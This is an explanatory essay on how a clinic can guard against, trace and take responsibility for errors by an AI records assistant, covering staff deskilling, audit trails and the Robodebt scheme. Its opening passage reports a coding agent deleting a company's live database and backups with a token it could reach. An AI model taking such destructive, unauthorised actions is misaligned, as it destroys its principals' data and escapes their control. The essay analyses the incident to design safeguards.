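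Crane blamed the agent, Railway and the way the industry markets AI safety. Crane also reported that the agent, when asked to explain the deletion, listed the safety rules it had broken. This response attracted attention, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterwards. The token and the missing delay explain much more. An ordinary faulty script with the same token, and no delay to stop it, could have done the same damage.

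The clinic's assistant has a different job from a coding agent, but the clinic could easily have two of the same weaknesses. Working on a copy did not protect PocketOS because the agent could get a password for the live system, so the clinic's test machine should hold no live logins. The agent could also delete the most convenient backups along with the original, so the clinic should keep at least one backup that neither the assistant nor the clerk whose login it uses can alter.

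### What each defence costs

The wrong phone numbers and the deleted database need different defences. Deleting a database takes seconds, but people notice it quickly. Wrong phone numbers accumulate slowly, and the main difficulty is noticing them.

The table applies several defences to the clinic's new form. It assumes that the assistant stops as soon as somebody finds the problem.

| Defence | Wrong records | Wrong copies | Cost |
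|---|---|---|---|
| None; found after 15 days | 600 | 1,800 | – |
| Stop when the form's layout is unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | Clerks type 40 updates a day (4 hours) until the clinic approves the form |
| Call ten updated numbers a day; found after two days | 80 | 240 | About 30 minutes a day |
| Limit of 200 updates a day; found after 15 days | 300 | 900 | Clerks type the other 200 (20 hours a day) |
| Three-day wait before copying; found after 15 days | 600 | 1,440 | Other systems are three days behind |
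| Calls and three-day wait together | 80 | 0 | Both costs |

Stopping at an unfamiliar layout is a form of validation between steps, in which software checks one step before the next begins. This check works perfectly in the example because it fits the problem, but the clinic might not have thought of it beforehand. More general checks also help. If each step of a 20-step task fails 1% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. If a check after each step catches 90% of failures in time to repeat the step correctly, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1% and the task's success rate rises to 98%.

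Checks can also stop correct work. If each one wrongly rejects 0.5% of good steps, 20 checks interrupt nearly 10% of correct updates. At 400 updates a day, clerks would have to review about 38 unnecessarily, which would take over an hour at two minutes each. The clinic should therefore put checks where an error would spread, such as after opening a record and before saving it, and leave out most of the others.

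It should also use exact comparisons where it can, such as comparing two phone numbers digit by digit, which needs no AI. Laban and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether an edited document still matched the original. On the difficult cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked similar to the originals.

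The daily calls are a form of reconciliation because they compare the records with an independent source. If 10% of the numbers are wrong and everyone answers, ten random calls a day have about a 65% chance of reaching at least one wrong number on the first day and about an 88% chance by the end of the second. The caller has to ask whose number it is, because a helpful relative who answers could otherwise hide the error. Agreement between two systems is evidence only if they got their information separately. The billing system copied its numbers from the patient records, so comparing the two would take less effort but would not reveal the errors.

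A daily limit reduces harm in proportion to the work it holds back, so using one to catch a small share of errors in normal traffic would delay a lot of correct work. It is much better at stopping a runaway process. If the assistant never has more than 450 updates to make in a day, a limit of 500 would not delay any normal work and would stop it from changing 20,000 records overnight. The clinic could set a lower limit for unusual actions, such as five address-history deletions a day, or zero.

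Delayed commitment means holding a change for a while before it becomes final or reaches other systems. On its own, the three-day wait prevents only a fifth of the wrong copies, because the clinic takes 15 days to find the problem. Combined with the calls, it prevents all of them. The delay has to be longer than the time it usually takes to notice an error. Railway's 48 hours is probably enough for a missing database but would be far too short for a wrong allergy entry. Delay also has risks, since a nurse using the regional record may ring a patient's old number while the new one is on hold.

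### Correcting the records

After a withdrawal trigger or a clerk stops the assistant, someone also has to stop the copying of records to other systems. Otherwise those systems may keep receiving wrong records while staff correct them. The clinic then has to find the 600 wrong records among the 6,000 that the assistant updated over the 15 days.

This is much easier with a record of every change. For each update, the record should show the old and new values, the form they came from, the time, the version of the assistant's instructions, and which systems received a copy. Staff could then pick out the 600 updates from the site with the new form. At two minutes each, checking those takes 20 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 6,000. Correcting the 1,800 copies could take another 60 hours if staff have to do it by hand.

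The main drawback of such a record is the risk to confidentiality. It would contain the former addresses of patients who have moved away from a violent partner, for example, so it needs at least as much protection as the patient records. The assistant should be able to add to it but not edit or delete anything.

Restoring a backup is the right way to recover a deleted database, but a poor way to correct wrong phone numbers. Restoring one from before the new form arrived would remove the 600 errors, but also 5,400 correct updates and every appointment, allergy and test result that staff had entered since. Restoring last night's backup would leave nearly all the errors in place.

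Even reversing only the 600 changes would be a mistake, because most of those patients sent in a form when their old number stopped working. The clinic has to enter the right number from each form instead. The assistant could do this with corrected instructions, after a test on a copy of the records. It should skip any record that somebody has changed since, and have a clerk approve the rest. It also has to update each patient's number in every system or report exactly where it stopped, because the clinic's own database can guarantee that a change is made completely or not at all (atomicity), but that guarantee doesn't cover the other three systems.

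Some consequences will be outside the records. For up to three weeks, the reminder service may have been sending details of patients' appointments to their relatives. The clinic can't recall those messages by correcting the records, so it has to list them, look first for patients who might be at risk if a relative knew about an appointment, and tell the people affected.

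## Keeping staff able to check the work and take it over

The clinic needs clerks who know the work well enough to correct 600 records, review updates or answer the assistant's questions. But clerks learned the work by doing tasks that the assistant now does. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. It can go unnoticed for years because nobody needs the lost skill while the machine is working.

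### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem predates office AI by decades. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about factory control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the system and take over when it fails.
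2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner.
3. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.
4. Dealing with an unusual situation requires knowledge of how the process works. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results. They don't retain much of it from classroom teaching alone.
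5. Good decisions also depend on knowing what the process is doing now. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.
6. Watching doesn't keep people ready. Even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves people with a job they could do well only if they were still doing the automated work themselves. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they hardly ever have to step in.

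Some steps in this argument have more evidence than others. For the loss of skill, Bainbridge cites studies that compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but none that followed the same people as their practice lapsed. Her examples involve processes that can go out of control in seconds or minutes, whereas a clerk who is unsure about a form can put it aside and ask a colleague. Bainbridge thinks people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. Having to take over suddenly is therefore less dangerous at the clinic than in a cockpit, but clerks can still forget skills they no longer use.

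### Four things staff can lose

Practised skill is the speed and accuracy that come from repetition. A clerk who used to type 80 updates a day will be slower after a year of typing none, and may have forgotten which screen holds the address history.

Staff can also forget why a procedure exists, even if they still remember its steps. A clerk may know that she should search by patient number but not why. If the number is missing, she may search by surname without checking the date of birth and open the wrong person's record. Recordings seldom capture such reasons, so the clinic may lose them if staff forget.

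Awareness of current cases is what a clerk learns by handling today's work, for example that one site has just changed its form. She loses it as soon as she stops handling the forms, however skilled she is. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers similarly reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they worked with AI. They reported practically no change in how they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own, though these are self-reports, not tests.

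Finally, new staff may never learn to do the task themselves. If a fifth of the clerks leave each year and their replacements only review the assistant's work, then after three years about half the staff will never have done the job (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

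### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

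The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

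A fall of this size among such experienced doctors is worrying, but AI may not have caused all of it. The centres also became busier. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they took more patients from the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they do much of the looking. Even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced. Using AI may have made them less careful both with and without it, or something else, such as the workload, may have lowered the rate.

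There are other reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, and these matter more for cancer. The adenoma detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could have happened by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring.

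If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and he also speculated about over-reliance.

The study is more relevant to the clinic's reviewing than to its typing. Like the doctors, a reviewer looks for something that is usually absent. But her task is easier, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how many more errors she would miss.

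### An accounting firm that had to relearn its own work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case closest to clerical work. Accountants at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees managed clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and vehicles. These assets lose value each year, and the country's accounting rules treat the loss differently from its tax rules. Accountants have to track the difference for years, because an error can be hard to trace later.

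In 2008, the firm bought software that did all this and produced finished tax reports. It worked very well. One accountant attended outside training and was supposed to keep the others up to date, but a colleague recalled not paying attention in the internal sessions because the rules were already built into the software. The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. When the tax agency asked a question, one of them pasted in the answer the software suggested.

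Seven years later, managers replaced several systems with a single one that lacked this function, not realising how much the accountants depended on it. The one accountant with up-to-date training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences in depreciation, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software had been doing it. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier.

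The accountants then rebuilt the skill by working out the old system's logic from past client data, studying the tax rules, asking colleagues in other departments and solving example cases in workshops. Managers made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline in skills as a pair of vicious circles. People can make a burdensome task easier by getting better at it, which is slow, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. If the software works well, they no longer follow what it does, check its results or keep their own knowledge up to date. As their skills fade, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which makes the software more attractive. Meanwhile, managers see good results and stop insisting on training.

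This gives the clinic some early signs to look for, since skill is hard to measure. The records manager could ask a clerk why the assistant stopped on a certain form, or what has recently changed in the rules for confidential addresses. A clerk who can't answer may still be approving updates as quickly as usual.

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, including some at the software company and one at a national accounting association. The interviewees described events from memory, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. The researchers discovered the problem by chance after it had caused trouble, so the case can't show how often automation ends this way. It also doesn't show that buying the software was a mistake. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered such software highly beneficial and blamed complacency. The firm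 had seven years of easier work before two difficult years, and the study doesn't quantify the benefits or the harm.

Much of this applies to the clinic, where staff also work with records, rules and reports that other people rely on. But calculating depreciation is much harder than changing an address, and a clerk could probably relearn ordinary updates in days. Insurer changes are a better comparison with depreciation because their rules vary by contract. The accounting software was also extremely reliable, whereas an assistant that makes visible mistakes may keep clerks more alert, at least until it improves.

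### Learning a task with AI help

Neither study covers people who have never done the work without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this case with 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python. The tasks required a library (a set of ready-made code) that was new to them, for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly gave half the developers an AI chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

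In Shen and Tamkin's study at Anthropic, participants who used AI while working with a new software library averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI, according to the company. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need when checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by running into errors and fixing them. That group did encounter more errors specific to the new library, according to The Decoder.

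How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, with average scores from 24% to 86%. The best scores came from people who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it. But there were only 26 people, or about four per pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

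Other experiments point in different directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, and two papers on software engineering and education describe these:

| Experiment | Effect on later work without AI |
|---|---|
| Trials with 1,222 people in total | Worse, mainly among those who asked for solutions and not hints |
| Nearly 1,000 students with GPT-4 | Exam scores 17% lower; a version that gave hints reduced the harm |
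| Fan and colleagues, 117 people | Better essays with AI, but no detectable difference in what people learned |
| Contractor and Reyes, 211 people | Test scores higher by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week |
| An AI code generator for ages 10–17 | No harm to later manual work |

The student trial comes from *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) and the one with children from *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026). In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the people who gained had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the AI. The results fit the idea that people can still learn when AI helps them think, but learn less when it does the work for them, though much of the evidence again depends on how people chose to use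 it.

A workflow assistant does the work by design, which puts a new clerk at the unfavourable end of this range. She may learn even less than the developers who delegated, because they at least had to tell the AI what they wanted. But handling an address change involves learning fewer new ideas than using a programming library. The developers also took their quiz straight after the task, and the study did not follow their skills over a longer period (InfoQ, 2026).

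### Skills that can safely lapse

People lose skills whenever they adopt a useful tool, and they are often right not to mind. Few drivers of automatic cars need to practise changing gear. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that organisations must let obsolete skills go if they are to benefit from technology, since maintaining those skills takes time away from learning something more useful.

The clinic therefore needs to decide which skills staff should keep. It can keep those they need to detect the assistant's errors, handle exceptions, or run the service in an outage, and let the rest lapse.

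| Skill | Detecting errors | Handling exceptions | Working in an outage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard shortcuts on the old form | No | No | No | Let it lapse |
| Typing updates quickly | No | No | Helpful | Keep only if cheap |
| Matching a form to the right patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Recognising an address that must stay confidential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Knowing which systems receive a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep in several people and in writing |
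| Deciding which updates can't wait | No | Sometimes | Yes | Keep |

The test works best before the clinic automates a task. By 2015, the accountants could not have listed allocating depreciation differences as a skill worth keeping, because they no longer knew that anybody had to do it. Clerks who still do the updates by hand can go through the task contract and say what each check requires them to know.

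Keeping one skill while dropping another is also harder than the table implies. A clerk may recognise a suspicious form only because she has typed thousands of ordinary ones. If she stops typing, she may lose both skills, and the clinic would have to teach recognising suspicious forms some other way.

### Five days without the assistant

Suppose the assistant's supplier has an outage lasting five working days, and 2,000 updates arrive in that time. The clinic's own records system still works, but the clinic has moved most of its clerks to other jobs and can spare only ten staff-hours a day for typing. The clerks will clear 500 updates if they still take six minutes per update, but only about 333 if lack of practice slows them to nine.

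| | Six minutes each | Nine minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Updates cleared in 50 staff-hours | 500 | 333 |
| Updates left after five days | 1,500 | 1,667 |
| Staff-hours a day needed to keep up | 40 | 60 |
| Working days to clear the backlog afterwards | 15 | 17 |

The last row assumes the assistant returns with a limit of 500 updates a day, enough for the 400 new updates and 100 old ones. The clinic could raise the limit temporarily, but then somebody would have to review the extra updates too.

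The clinic completes 167 fewer updates because its clerks are out of practice, but three-quarters of the work would remain even if they had all kept their old speed, mainly because there are too few people. If a clinic's only plan for outages is to keep a few clerks in practice, it will still fall far behind. It also needs to know who from reception or billing can help, and whether they have logins.

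The clerks would probably speed up as the week went on, because typing skills return quickly, unlike the accountants' knowledge of depreciation. If their time per update fell steadily from nine minutes on the first day to six on the fifth, they would complete about 408 updates.

Since most updates have to wait, the order in which the clerks do them matters. About ten of the 2,000 concern patients whose address is confidential. Until a clerk enters the new address, the clinic may keep sending letters to the home that a patient has fled. If the clerks work through the forms in order of arrival, they will reach two or three of these at the faster speed and one or two at the slower one. If they first spend ten seconds comparing each form with a list of patients who have a confidentiality flag or are waiting for an urgent test result, the sorting will take about five and a half hours and leave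 time for only 444 updates, or 296 at the slower speed. But they would reach all ten confidential addresses at either speed, so sorting the forms protects these patients more than working faster does.

Sorting works only if somebody knows that such a list is needed and how to produce it. A clerk who has only ever approved the assistant's updates may not know this.

### Comparing the remedies

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can also prepare them for rare events, but nobody can train people for unforeseen faults, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. She finds it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

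For the clinic, there are four main options. The table assumes that four clerks still work on updates.

| Remedy | At the clinic | Staff-hours a month | What it preserves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | Clerks type 20 randomly chosen updates a day | 40 | Practised skill and awareness of current cases | Includes a confidential address only once in ten days |
| Rotation | Clerks swap between updates, reception and billing every month | A few, for handovers | Knowledge held by more than one person | A clerk may review during her turn and never do the work |
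| Outage drills | The assistant is off for half a day every three months | Under 2 | Knowing what to do first and whom to call | Too rare to maintain speed |
| Training on hard cases | Each clerk spends an hour a month on staged cases in a copy of the records | 4 | Judgement about exceptions and the reasons for rules | Covers only cases that the trainer has thought of |

None of the studies above compared these remedies, so any ranking is a judgement. Training on hard cases looks like the best value, because it gives clerks the practice they most need for reviewing, and ordinary work provides little of it. Clerks may tune out of lectures, as the accountant did in her training sessions, so each clerk should have to decide what to do with a case before anyone explains it. The trainer can take new cases from the assistant's recent errors.

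Drills cause little disruption, and they can reveal practical problems such as an expired login or a list that nobody can produce. In a half-day drill with the assistant switched off, 200 updates arrive and the clerks clear about 50. The assistant can process the rest when it is switched back on, except for any urgent ones, which the clerks should find and handle during the drill.

Rotation would have helped the accounting firm, which lost most of its knowledge when one person left. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention from approval fatigue. At the clinic, each clerk's month on updates should include some work by hand.

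Scheduled manual work is the most obvious remedy and the most expensive. At $25 an hour, having clerks type 20 updates a day costs about $12,000 a year. If this practice kept them at six minutes per update, it would save 25 hours, or $625, on the 500 updates in a five-day outage, so speed alone can't justify the cost. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas, which suggests that regular manual work may not be enough to keep people attentive.

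Manual work is easier to justify if the clinic also uses the same 20 updates for a small parallel run. This gives it 400 comparisons a month and a current error rate for both the clerks and the assistant. It can run fewer comparisons if it doesn't need that many.

New clerks should do more of this work by hand than anyone else. Each could type her first 300 updates, which takes about 30 hours, starting on a copy of the records where she can make and correct her own mistakes. Those 300 may not include a confidential address, so the clinic should add a few. She should start approving the assistant's updates only after she can explain why each confidential address needed different treatment.

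## Assigning responsibility in sensitive settings

Even well-trained clerks will sometimes approve a wrong entry. If such an error harms a patient, the clinic has to settle separately who caused it, who has to answer for it, who is legally liable, and who has to repair the damage.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the clinic lets the assistant enter allergies from letters, with a clerk's approval. A letter from a patient's previous doctor lists a penicillin allergy. The clinic's allergy screen has the fault that NHS England warned about, so a search for "penicill" brings up only penicillamine, an arthritis drug. The assistant enters penicillamine, and a clerk approves it. Eleven days later, a doctor at the clinic sees no penicillin allergy in the record and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction, spends two nights in hospital and recovers.

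People cause an error if something they did, or failed to do, made it more likely. They answer for it if they have to explain it and change the procedure. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can penalise them or make them pay. People with a duty to repair must correct the records and help the patient.

| | Possible part in causing the error | Answers for | Legal liability | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
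| Process owner (the records manager) | Never tested the assistant on penicillin | The allergy procedure as a whole | Usually falls on the clinic as her employer | Corrects the record, tells the patient and looks for similar entries |
| Reviewer (the clerk) | Approved the wrong drug | Her own check | Usually falls on the clinic | Reports what she saw |
| Manager who approved the widening (the operations director) | Accepted results from phone numbers as evidence about allergies | The decision to add allergies | Usually falls on the clinic | Provides the staff and money for corrections |
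| IT department | Did not pass on a warning that the model had changed | Logins, logs and updates | Usually falls on the clinic | Stops further copying and traces the copies |
| Vendor of the assistant | Supplied a model that took the only drug on offer | The product, and notice of changes to it | To the clinic under the contract, and perhaps to the patient | Fixes the fault and warns other customers |

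The company that supplied the allergy screen also helped cause the error, and the doctor, who could have asked the patient about allergies, may have too. With so many causes, everyone can truthfully point to someone else, so the clinic needs one process owner who has to explain the whole chain, even if her own part in it was small.

Liability depends on the country and the contract, but employers generally pay for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work. The clinic may then try to recover some of the money from the vendor, so it should check before signing whether the contract caps what the vendor would owe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so injured patients there will also be able to claim directly from its maker without proving negligence. They will still have to show that the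 software was defective, which may be difficult if it chose the only drug on the list.

The records manager should correct the wrong allergy and tell the patient the same day, without waiting to find out who was to blame. The error may already be in the regional record, where another doctor could rely on it that night.

### Tracing the entry

To find out what happened, the clinic needs an audit trail, a set of records that lets somebody reconstruct one case from beginning to end. For the allergy entry, it might look like this:

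| Question | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the scope? | Gate decision | The operations director permitted allergy entries on 2 March. The only test results attached are for phone numbers. |
| Which version acted? | Version log | The vendor replaced the model on 9 April. Its notice went to the IT department, and nobody repeated the tests. |
| What did the assistant see? | Saved letter and screenshots | The letter lists penicillin. The search offered only penicillamine. |
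| What did it change? | Change log | At 15:14 on 14 April, the allergy field went from empty to "penicillamine". The regional record received a copy that night. |
| Who reviewed it? | Approval log | A clerk approved it after six seconds. Her screen showed the drug's name but not the letter. It was her 212th approval that day. |
| Who relied on it? | Prescribing log | A doctor opened the allergy list on 25 April and prescribed amoxicillin. |

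Each row could change who the clinic holds responsible. If the clinic had only the change log and the clerk's name, it would see only that the assistant made a mistake and the clerk let it through. The other rows show that a decision was made without evidence, a notice went to the wrong place, and the approval screen made checking almost impossible.

The version log shows a change of model, which may have caused the error. To find out, the clinic would have to run the letter through each model perhaps 20 times on a copy of the records, because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors point out, an agent can act differently on identical prompts. If the old model also picks penicillamine nearly every time, the change of model probably didn't matter. The test is possible only if the clinic has saved the inputs the assistant received. Asking the assistant why it chose the drug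 can't replace the test, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's explanation was poor evidence.

The agencies also describe a harder case, in which several agents together approve a payment or update a record and the result is wrong. Each agent has a narrow job and keeps its own log, so nobody can tell which step or design choice caused the error. The clinic can reduce the problem by giving every letter a reference number that appears in all the logs. The agencies recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents and a record of each time one agent gives another authority.

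They also warn that complete logs become huge and repetitive. A clinic doesn't need to keep all of an agent's working notes. Two 200-kilobyte screenshots for each of 8,000 monthly updates come to about 3.2 gigabytes a month, which costs very little to store. Protecting the screenshots costs more, because they show patients' records.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The clerk is the easiest person to blame, since she had the last chance to stop the entry and her name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

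One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

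Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning returned whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, which could make the correction seem like a mistake. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

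Elish contrasts these with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made it display that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and because the technicians could have learned of it only from patients who complained of pain.

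The comparison suggests asking what the clerk could have known and what she could have done about it. The answers differ across four versions of the same approval.

| What the clerk could know | What she could do | Is it fair to blame her? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows only "Add allergy: penicillamine?" | Approve, or refuse without a reason | No |
| The letter is in another window, and 200 approvals are waiting | Open it and fall behind | Hardly; her manager set the pace |
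| The letter is beside the entry, but nobody has taught her that the two drugs differ | Refuse, if she happens to notice | Only slightly; the process owner answers for her training |
| The letter is beside the entry, she practised this exact mix-up last week, and she has 15 entries to check that day | Correct it with one click | Yes, for her own check |

The clerk in the audit trail is in the first row, but even the clerk in the last row might deserve little more than a reminder. If careful clerks catch 70% of planted errors, the clinic has designed a process in which it expects them to miss 30%. A clerk who misses one error is therefore performing normally, unlike one who approves a whole batch unread.

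The clinic can also plant the mix-up in the other clerks' queues to see whether they would have made the same mistake. It has to do this before news of the accident spreads, because afterwards everyone will be looking for penicillamine. If most of the clerks approve the mix-up too, the screen or the training is at fault. If they have all stopped reading, none of them is entirely excused, but the result suggests that their manager should have noticed.

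Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, mostly in the United States, and says little about legal liability. Her concept also isn't enough to decide who is responsible in a given case, because calling a person a crumple zone already assumes that she had too little control. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be. If reviewers were never held accountable, their approvals would provide no assurance.

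### Whether anybody is responsible

If it is unfair to blame the clerk, it might be unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this worry its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. Applied to the clinic, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody wrote a rule telling the assistant to enter penicillamine. Its behaviour comes from training, so neither the vendor nor the clinic could foresee this particular entry.
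3. The assistant can't be responsible either, because it can't pay compensation or meaningfully explain itself.
4. So nobody is responsible.

The usual reply to step 1 is that blame is only one kind of responsibility. The clinic couldn't foresee this particular error, but it knew there would be some, and had estimated three a month among 300 allergies. It chose the tool, set its scope, kept the savings and could have stopped using it at any time. Employers are responsible for their staff's mistakes in much the same way, even though they can't predict who will make one or when. So somebody still has to explain the error, pay for the harm and correct the record, even if no individual deserves blame.

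The gap is also older than machine learning. Elish cites four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, all of which apply even to an ordinary payroll program: too many people contribute to a system, they treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

I find the reply convincing for an organisation that really can choose, but that is not every organisation.

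A small clinic can't inspect the model or refuse updates, but the vendor can inspect it and hold updates back. If every contract makes the clinic answerable for everything, the clinic will take the blame even for failures that only the vendor could have prevented. Compensation alone may also change nothing, because an insurer can pay it without anyone having to explain what went wrong. The agencies therefore advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

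### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly responsibility can fail with technology much simpler than a language model. From 2015 to 2019, the government used rule-based automation to recover supposed welfare overpayments. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions.

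That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the scheme came about and who knew what. Its overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, begins with the earlier manual practice. The Department of Human Services already compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for more specific pay information before deciding whether a debt existed.

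Under Robodebt, the discrepancy alone could produce a debt. If the person didn't explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer reported, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses his job and correctly declares no income for the other 16. His $13,000 averages $500 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight he was out of work.

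The department wanted to remove its own staff from most cases because the savings depended on it. In September 2016, the scheme went from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review the first 866,857 discrepancies.

The work of checking passed to the recipients, who had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and failing to respond led to averaging. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots before the full launch. By late January 2017, the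 system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with online.

A clinic might be tempted to take the same shortcut. It could stop checking new allergy entries itself, text each patient their entry and treat silence as agreement. If 40% of patients replied, nobody would have checked the entries for the other 60%.

The Royal Commission attributed the harm to the conduct of ministers and officials rather than to a computer error. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. When the press reported wrong debts in early 2017, ministers defended the scheme. Officials gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and ministers then cited his favourable report as proof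 that the scheme was lawful. Outside solicitors advised in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had their draft advice completed or acted on it. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised against it.

People disagree about how much automation contributed to the harm Robodebt caused. Anton van den Hengel, in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), argued that the problems came from human decisions, which automation merely applied at scale. The Royal Commission, as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Both views seem right. Officials chose an unlawful method, and a compliance officer who followed it would have produced the same wrong debt. But an officer who rang the employer could have found the error,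 and officers could not have sent 20,000 notices a week.

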